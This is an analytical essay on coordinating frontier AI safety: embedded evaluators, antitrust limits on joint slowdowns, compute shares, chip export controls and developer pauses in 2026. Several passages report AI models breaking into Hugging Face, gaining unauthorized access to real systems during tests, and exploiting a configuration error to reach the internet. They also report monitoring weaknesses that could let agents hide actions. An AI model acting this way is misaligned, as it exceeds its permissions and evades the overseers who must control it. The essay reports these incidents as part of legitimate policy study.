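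Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic can require METR to redact passages in a few predetermined categories, but METR may tell the public if it thinks a redaction was unjustified.

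METR has contradicted Anthropic before. METR (2026) found that the company's February 2026 report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR says that in another project, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

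Accenture is a less convincing choice. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators ask that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI was further behind. In October it was still finalising contracts with its assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The White House accord does not specify how reviews should work, so Google, Meta and xAI can decide what reviews their promise requires.

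Even a willing evaluator depends on the company's goodwill. On 5 October, ten days before Anthropic announced METR's terms, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Both companies disputed parts of that account. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave them a more complete set of records only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The two groups stood by their findings but said that fear of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators had influenced their wording and redactions.

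Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners, however, work for an authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR can only publish, and Anthropic could end the arrangement, though doing so would look bad. METR's report of 5 November, from a separate study that began before the embedded team, illustrates the difference. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier and that the pace could rise further, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that the company had redacted a lot because explaining the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. The public learned something important from the report,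 but nothing in the arrangement obliged Anthropic to slow down.

### Why a pledge among rivals is fragile

A developer that waits while others continue can lose customers, researchers and investors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US federal competition authorities, called the rivalry among model makers "pretty ferocious" in August and cited their near-weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

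Developers protect themselves with escape clauses in their safety policies. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic's approach allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them. This is understandable, since one company's caution does little good if a careless company builds the same system. But the clause makes the careful company's promise depend on what every other developer does, as with any weakest-link good. Each new competitor, even one that has made no commitments, makes the promise less likely to hold.

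Amodei answers that competition can also improve behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" is a plausible account of how testing policies spread, because adopting a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than losing good researchers. A long delay is a larger sacrifice, and recruits who want to work on the best models may not admire it. Amodei concedes that his company has most influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about the industry, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example therefore encourages others to race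 towards more powerful AI as well as towards better practices.

The sequel accepts much of that criticism. It calls for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Such a law would bind every company in the country, including those that would never have made a pledge.

### Competition law

Rival companies that agree to produce less usually break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could count as one. According to Holland & Knight, its legality depends largely on how a court classifies it. A bare restriction on output is illegal whatever its motive, but if the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court weighs its benefits against the harm to competition.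 A promise to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, carries much less legal risk than a promise to slow down together. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection.

A good cause may not excuse an agreement to limit competition. An engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that defence and said that arguments for exempting a profession from competition should be made to Congress.

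Amodei anticipated the problem, writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Six days after his essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, alleging that the executives' public replies to it were part of an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Their case looks weak on the public evidence, because the executives praised a proposal without agreeing on any limit, and Amodei is unlikely to have asked for permission to negotiate a deal that already existed. The lawsuit will still make company lawyers cautious about the next meeting.

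The Trump administration has been unsympathetic to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Ferguson, giving what he described as his personal view, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption from competition law, because the combination could shut out challengers (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

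OpenAI says the companies do not need an antitrust waiver to talk about safety, and that it had already been doing so with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Several competition experts partly agree, since the American authorities have long allowed companies to share information about cybersecurity. So the law lets developers exchange warnings and admit evaluators, but it becomes an obstacle when they try to agree on a slower pace of development, which is where they most need commitments from one another.

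An American waiver would not protect the developers abroad either. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI developers could argue that their agreement would protect the public, whereas the carmakers' harmed it, but they would have to make that argument to European regulators as well as American ones.

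### Private regulators

An independent body could set standards without rival developers having to negotiate with one another. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments authorise private organisations to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified companies would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Several certifiers would compete, with safeguards to stop them from competing on leniency. They could also pass safety information between companies that might break competition law by exchanging it directly.

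Ball would have them certify the whole company, because models change almost weekly and a rule written for one type of model soon doesn't apply to the next type. Certifying the company would also cover systems that it uses only internally.

Private bodies may also work across borders more easily than governments. A certifier can contract with developers in California, Paris and Hangzhou and apply the same standard to all three without a treaty, whereas a government inspector needs another government's permission to enter a data centre in that country. Shipping has worked partly this way for generations. Private classification societies such as Lloyd's Register inspect ships worldwide, insurers rely on their certificates, and many governments let them carry out official inspections of ships flying their flags.

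Shipping also shows how private certification can fail. The tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in 1999 although an Italian classification society had certified it, and French courts later held the society partly responsible for the damage. Shipowners choose and pay the societies that inspect their ships, and AI developers would likewise choose and pay their certifiers. A certifier can work in any country, but the reward Ball proposes, limited liability, would apply only under the law of the legislature that granted it. A Chinese developer would therefore have little reason to seek an American certificate unless Beijing or the developer's foreign customers valued it.

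Amodei argues, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that obeying AI regulations should not shield companies from liability for harm they cause through carelessness. This position is against his company's financial interest, since Anthropic would be among the first to benefit from such a shield.

### What company policies leave out

Mengesha's March 2026 paper finds a different weakness in the developers' policies. They cover how each company will try to prevent a disaster, but barely address how several companies would respond together if prevention failed. Such preparation is a public good, so companies do too little of it. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger for action leaves managers less freedom.

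Mengesha draws on experiments in which players had to contribute enough money together to avert a simulated climate disaster. When they did not know the amount needed, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI developers face the same uncertainty, since none of them knows at what point a system becomes uncontrollable or what its rivals would do if they reached that point.

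The proposed remedy is a registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory. Developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would check the plans for gaps and contradictions. Companies with good plans might win public contracts or lighter supervision, and those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a deposit.

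During the five days when Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, it could have used such a plan to find out which developers to call and what they had promised to check. Competitors would also give up less than they would in a slowdown, because they would disclose their intentions without giving up any research. But the developers could not create the registry alone, because it needs a public authority to run it and administer the rewards and penalties.

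### Who gave them the job

Citizens cannot vote out the board of OpenAI as they can a government that handles AI badly. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would benefit the leader.

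Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere objected to rules from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with that group, so it has an interest too. Licences and audits burden small companies more, because they have less revenue to pay for them, while a speed limit on self-improving AI would restrict the leading companies first. Readers can therefore judge each proposal separately, by whether it would burden Anthropic even if its rivals also complied. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

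### What Chinese developers have committed to

Amodei's second step leaves Chinese developers out. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The complaint is reasonable, and American companies would struggle to sustain a slowdown if Chinese developers didn't slow down too.

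Chinese developers have also made some promises. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, but none of the three had published a framework by the end of 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect their data and systems, and be more open about what their models can do, but not to set thresholds at which they would hold a model back. The Shanghai AI Lab's framework does more on testing, but the lab is a state-supported research institute and cannot speak for the companies.

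No Chinese developer is known to have offered outsiders the access that METR has at Anthropic, and Beijing is unlikely to let a Californian organisation examine its leading companies from the inside. A Chinese evaluator could do the work, but its reports would reassure American developers only if it had freedom to publish similar to METR's. That would be hard to secure because the Chinese government controls what organisations may say about sensitive technology.

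## How far control of compute decides who can lead

Most candidates have very little of the compute that frontier AI depends on, and some analysts think this rules them out. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argued that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have "critical leverage over the rules and norms" for its use. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (*The Compute Coalition*, 2026) expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power and want democracies to pull ahead while they can.

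Others think a country can influence AI through its markets or the parts it supplies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that large American technology companies have already changed their behavior because they need access to the European market, and that American AI depends on equipment, memory and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea. But it also describes regulation without independent capability as "dependence management", so its case for levers other than compute is cautious.

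The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. A country with no power to stop a training run in Texas might still write the safety test that every developer uses. The dispute over compute matters most when a leader has to restrain someone who wants to continue.

### Where the usual figures come from

In a September 2026 article for The Korea Times, Miailhe wrote, without naming a source, that the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent. *Relative AI Computational Power*, a February 2026 chart from the bank MUFG, shows almost the same split and credits the US Federal Reserve and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources used in AI.

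The figures almost certainly come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, some of whom worked at Epoch AI. They searched public records for AI supercomputers, which they defined as systems of AI chips on one campus with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing performance they found, and China about 15 per cent. Their totals for the EU work out at roughly 5 per cent.

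The survey found only 10 to 20 per cent of the capacity that fitted its definition. It included about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues still thought the national shares were broadly right, because they could check them against other data. They were less sure about China, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as a minimum.

The measured US lead over China also depends on how precise the chips' arithmetic is. Newer AI chips run much faster when they use less precise numbers. In the survey, the United States has about five times China's capacity if every chip does 16-bit arithmetic, but nearly eight times if each chip uses the least precise arithmetic it supports.

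A bigger problem is that the figures rely on a count of chips from March 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it grew about sixfold between March 2025 and September 2026, so the count missed most of the chips in use by then.

The best recent estimate uses customs records and domestic production instead of announced systems. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States by October 2026 and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. The American share is almost the same as in the previous count, while the Chinese share is lower and the rest of the world's is higher. The change of method probably explains some of the difference.

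### Location, ownership and use

These shares describe where the chips are, but their owners and users may be in other countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, and some of that compute is outside the United States. Large American cloud companies control 35 per cent of all computing capacity in Europe, according to Allianz Trade's *AI is rewiring global trade*, so they control part of the EU's 5 per cent share.

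AI developers often do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. A government that wanted to limit their training could therefore act through those cloud companies, which can see how many chips a customer is using even if they cannot see what the chips are used for.

Chinese companies rent compute too, often on American chips in countries such as Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that this rented capacity supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute. If the other three-fifths is the 10 per cent of the world's compute that is inside China, Chinese companies can use about 17 per cent of the world's compute. This figure is rough because it combines two estimates made in different ways.

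The country where a data centre stands can inspect it or cut off its power, and the country where the owner has its headquarters can fine or instruct the company. Liu and Turobov (2026) warn in *AI supply chain country report* that neither the location nor the headquarters alone gives a government control. Swiss companies, for example, are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland.

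### What each coalition could enforce

| Coalition | Share in March 2025 | Share in October 2026 | Could enforce | Could not enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 90% | 82% | Limits on nearly all of today's frontier training | Limits on training elsewhere, or on models already downloaded |
| United States and EU | 80% | about 77%, if the EU still has 5% | Common rules for most Western developers, and conditions for selling in both markets | Limits on Chinese developers |
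| Everyone except the United States and China | 10% | 18% | Conditions for selling in their own markets, and liability for damage there | Limits on American or Chinese training |

The United States supplies most of the compute in the first two coalitions. The EU would add only 5 percentage points to an American coalition's share of compute, but it would also bring a large market and a law that already covers frontier models, which matter more. China would add 10 to 15 points, but its consent is more important because only the Chinese government can regulate Chinese developers.

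Even with only 10 per cent of the world's compute, the countries outside the United States and China could in principle carry out many large training runs. Stanford HAI puts the global stock at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, so a tenth would be about 1.7 million. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed in practice, about 29,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Belfield's plan, in 100 days. These countries would have enough chips for nearly 60 such runs at once, or about six runs ten times as large.

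Most of those chips are scattered and used for other work, but the calculation gives an idea of the gap that an agreement between the two largest holders would leave. That gap is serious if safety is a weakest-link good. To close it, the two holders would need some control over who gets future chips.

### The chip supply chain

Making an advanced AI chip involves several chokepoints, stages that few firms control and others cannot quickly replace. The times in this table are rough judgements based on past projects.

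| Stage | Main firms | Nearest alternative | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography (printing circuits with light) | ASML, Netherlands | A Chinese prototype | Five to ten years or more |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Taiwan | Samsung and Intel; SMIC in China, further behind | Four or five years for a new plant, longer for a new firm |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, United States | CXMT, China | Several years |
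| Design | Nvidia, United States | Google, Amazon and AMD; Huawei in China | Two to four years for a new chip |

ASML is the only company that sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. It shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology for large-scale production until 2019. China is trying to develop its own machine in less time. A Reuters investigation in December 2025 described a prototype in Shenzhen that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

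TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. It announced an Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, so even the company with the most experience needed more than four years to reproduce its own methods in another country.

Memory limits the supply of AI chips more than it used to. The chips need stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and this memory made up about two-thirds of their component costs by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

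Design is the easiest stage of chip production for a rich company to enter, as Google and Amazon have shown by designing their own chips. But it gives governments outside the US little leverage, because nearly all the leading designers are American.

Japanese companies make much of the equipment and silicon wafers that chipmakers use, and most of the light-sensitive chemicals, though Japan does not dominate any stage in the table.

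### Why these positions are hard to use against Washington

In principle, the Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese governments could together refuse to supply American AI developers until those developers accepted safety rules, but they would first have to overcome practical difficulties. Machines already in TSMC's factories would keep making chips after a Dutch embargo, although they would eventually need parts and servicing. These machines also make chips for phones and cars, so the embargo would hurt many buyers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. A South Korean boycott would leave Micron free to raise its prices and expand.

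The United States also has leverage over these suppliers, partly because ASML gets its light source from a subsidiary in San Diego. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. In December 2024 Washington extended this authority to more foreign-made goods and added controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. It exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar controls. The exemption rewarded both countries for following American policy, and Washington could easily withdraw it.

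Most of these governments also rely on American military protection, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter China. Brookings expects that even a cautious independent effort by middle powers could bring threats of tariffs, stricter licences for AI chips or pressure through security relationships. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The department may never have sent the letter, but if that rule became policy, a separate safety coalition of chip suppliers might count as such an initiative.

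So far, the Netherlands has used its position mainly at the urging of the United States. It stopped ASML from sending its most advanced machine to China in 2019, after American lobbying, and restricted exports of some older machines in 2023.

A country can also lose some leverage by using export controls, as Japan did. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers kept producing and moved some of their purchases to other suppliers, so they depended less on Japan. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023.

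Brookings concludes that middle powers should not use their positions as suppliers to apply pressure, and treats mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides. This seems right for any single government. These positions might protect suppliers from another sudden loss of access to American models and win them a hearing on safety, but are unlikely to force American developers to slow down.

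### How export controls work as a lever

Under an export control, a company needs a government licence to send listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The government can refuse the licence or attach conditions. Belfield's plan would use this power to reward safety, but the US government has used it mainly to slow China.

The United States has often changed its restrictions on chip exports. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* traces them from October 2022, when the United States first limited sales of advanced chips to China. The Biden administration tightened the restrictions a year later and announced worldwide licensing in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce that rule. In late 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a fairly advanced chip, the H200. From December 2025 to May 2026, his administration approved shipments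 of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies.

A buyer will change its conduct to keep getting chips only if it expects to be rewarded for complying. These reversals would make that hard to believe, even if the next conditions concerned safety.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on renting chips from a distance. Chinese companies had been able to use chips that they could not import, by paying a data centre in another country to run their work. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the details:

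- The limit covers linked data centres together, so a provider cannot avoid it by spreading the work across several sites.
- It can apply to chips that a data centre installed years ago, and existing providers have 90 days to get a licence.
- Most sales of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence as well, unless the buyer is American.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said on ChinaTalk that the limit is about 800 H100s. At the rate used earlier, 800 chips would take about ten years to complete a training run that 29,000 could finish in 100 days. The rule also covers models that someone else trains on remote chips and supplies to Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

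The licences extend American power by letting the US government regulate how a company in Johor, Malaysia, uses machines it already owns. A later administration could add safety conditions to them. Data centres will also have to record who their customers are and who owns those customers. Inspectors would need these records for almost any agreement on AI training.

But the rule does not apply inside the United States, and McGuire expects Chinese companies to move their rented computing to Northern Virginia. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The Commerce Department used to advise that export controls did not cover selling computing power as a service, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported a bill to give it authority over such sales.

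Smuggling weakens every version of the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chips that report their location could help, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest in them among American policymakers. Nvidia offers its customers location-reporting software but has opposed a law that would require it.

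### What the controls cost in trust

The rule came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing objected to it. A Chinese trade scholar told Global Times that the United States needed to address the "negative factors" it had introduced. The meeting went ahead and both leaders spoke warmly of it, so the damage was limited. Still, a government that sees chip controls as an attempt to hold it back will be slower to believe that a proposed limit on training is about safety.

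Other countries also have reason to worry. The department may penalise governments that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* criticised the Biden administration's tiered limits because middle-tier countries would turn to open models, for which China is the leading supplier. The new rule names only five countries, but it gives them the same incentive to turn to open models.

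The controls also reduce the leverage they create. The United States cannot threaten to withhold chips that it already refuses to sell, and each refusal sends more customers to Huawei. Supporters of the controls could reply that Huawei is too far behind for this to matter soon, and Epoch AI's production estimates support that reply. Still, the United States would probably have the most bargaining power if it supplied chips steadily and could cut them off. The licences of early 2026 came close to this arrangement, but nobody appears to have tied them to a safety commitment.

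### Whether the concentration will last

A lead in compute would matter less if others could match frontier models with far fewer chips. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the main reason to expect this. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That December, Britain's AI Security Institute cited a gap of four to eight months.

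The gap between the top American and Chinese models depends on what testers measure. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that in March 2026 they were only 2.7 per cent apart in a ranking based on users' preferences. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 and soon let anyone download it. A joint American and British assessment found it significantly weaker than the newest American models at hacking. For frontier safety, the hacking result is more informative than the preference ranking.

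Training is also becoming more efficient. Stanford HAI notes that the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B did about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The two models may differ on other tests, and a small model can still take a lot of compute to train.

On current figures, however, Europe will have even less chance of matching the largest training runs in 2030 than it has now. Pilz and colleagues found that the cost of the leading AI supercomputer had doubled every year and calculated that it would reach about $200 billion in 2030 if the trend continued. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Brookings, while the EU hopes to raise €30 billion in public and private money for its planned AI "gigafactories".

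The largest training runs are becoming more concentrated, even as any given ability takes less compute to reproduce, and both trends can continue together. At the rate Ho and colleagues cited, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls about 3.2-fold each year, while the world's stock of compute grows 3.3-fold. Together, these changes would let the world train roughly ten times as many models of that ability each year as the year before.

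How far control of compute decides who can lead depends partly on which models are dangerous. If only the newest models could cause a catastrophe, the few governments with the most compute could restrain them for years. If any model with a fixed level of skill at hacking or biology could cause one, those governments can only delay the spread of such models, and they would need to use that time to build defences.

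Open-weight developers may depend on the frontier more than the short gap between them suggests. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would put American developers about 13 months ahead, but that Chinese developers close roughly half of that lead by distilling American models. If this is right, a slowdown at the American frontier would also slow some of the followers, because they would have less to copy.

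### Which tasks need compute

Limiting frontier AI development requires the agreement of whoever controls the compute. Only the United States and China can directly limit most of the largest training runs, and only a supplier of chips can make access to them conditional on safety rules. Verification depends on the same governments because inspectors need their permission to enter the data centres, although a third country could design the methods and supply the inspectors.

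Much of the other work of coordination needs little or no compute. Norway and Finland set an agenda with text messages, and Singapore got scientists from both sides to agree on research priorities. Testing takes some compute, a lot of expertise, and access that a developer or its government can withdraw. The regulators of a large market can require testing and incident reports as a condition of access, as described earlier, up to the point where the developer would rather leave. None of this can force a long pause on an unwilling developer, but it could make one easier to agree on and to check.

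This conclusion could be wrong in either direction, and the next year or two should provide some evidence. If the European Commission ordered an American developer to change how it trained its models, and the developer did so everywhere instead of leaving the EU, that would be strong evidence that a market can restrain frontier training too. The case that control of compute decides who can lead would be stronger if Washington offered chips in return for safety rules and the buyers followed them.

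The November rule may also test how much compute matters. The Institute for Progress estimate implies a lead of about 3.25 months for each doubling of the American advantage (13 months for four doublings). If the rule removed all the rented capacity, which is two-fifths of China's compute, the American advantage would grow about 1.7-fold and the Chinese lag would grow by about two and a half months, or just over one month after allowing for distillation. Such a small change would probably not show up in ordinary rankings. To detect it, testers would have to run the same tests of dangerous abilities on each new American and Chinese model, and the cloud companies would have to show that the work had not moved to data centers in Virginia.

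## Who has borne costs, and whether others followed

Nearly every candidate for leadership claims to take the danger of frontier AI seriously, but one that meant to race ahead could claim the same. A sacrifice is better evidence when a racer would lose more by making it than an actor willing to slow down would. Suppose any developer gains 5 if its rivals believe it is holding back, because they may then slow down too. A six-week delay loses 3 for a developer that would accept a slower pace anyway, and 6 for one determined to win. Only the first developer gains overall by delaying, so rivals can take a delay as evidence that a developer is willing to slow down. The numbers are invented, and the reasoning fails if a racer would lose no more from a delay than anyone else.

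Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). One of their examples was Anthropic, which had trained a first version of its model Claude by mid-2022 but held it back. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, but it explained its decision publicly only in 2023, so no rival could have followed its example at the time.

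Three questions help to judge a sacrifice:

1. What did the actor give up? Lost time, money or sales that outsiders can check are better evidence than the actor's own description.
2. Did it do so to bring others along? It may have stopped because its own system failed, because a law required it or because the product wasn't ready.
3. Did anyone else then act? A later action isn't necessarily a response, so it helps if the follower gives its reasons.

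A pause that fails the second question can still make people safer, but it is weak evidence of what the actor would do if nothing had gone wrong and a rival were catching up.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

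OpenAI had already loosened its own policy in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. There is no evidence that Anthropic copied OpenAI.

A conditional promise can be more honest than an absolute one that a company would break under pressure. It can also help with coordination if the condition is that others hold back too. Anthropic's condition instead depended on how far ahead the company was. Rivals could not get Anthropic to pause by pausing themselves, unless they also fell behind.

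### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI restricted its research as soon as it learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts at a task) on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August and that some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

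On 7 August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because early evidence suggested the model might be capable of critical cyberattacks. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns. OpenAI launched Astra in early September, so the delay was short.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not put a price on them. The only figure it gave was for the new monitoring, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Monitoring is a continuing expense, so it may eventually cost more than the pause did.

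Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose a pause, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. On 30 July it had revealed three incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems during tests. According to Reuters, it stopped external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks". It also briefly stopped its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company paused training in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August Anthropic had resumed the tests and most of the training.

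Halting a test is an odd form of restraint because it also delays information about what a model can do. It slows development only if the company holds the model back until it has the results.

Neither company paused mainly to get its rivals to pause too. OpenAI said it paused because of its own incident and Astra's abilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the summer measures as pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed, and distinguishes this from pacing across the field, which needs coordination between companies and governments. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misbehaviour this severe, which was reason enough to stop and improve them.

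The company had made a larger sacrifice in the spring, before any of these incidents. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. It did not describe these measures in detail until 31 August, so they could hardly have influenced its rivals in April.

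No developer is known to have paused because another had done so. There is clearer evidence that disclosure spread. Anthropic says it found its own three incidents in an investigation prompted by OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach. Google and Meta have also reported cases since July in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. Admitting a failure is probably less embarrassing once a competitor has admitted one.

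### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It resumed training on 1 October, after tightening its security and blocking internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

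The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. The UN panel estimated that each doubling takes four to seven months, so even if all of OpenAI's progress had stopped during the pauses, it would have lost only about an eighth to a fifth of one doubling.

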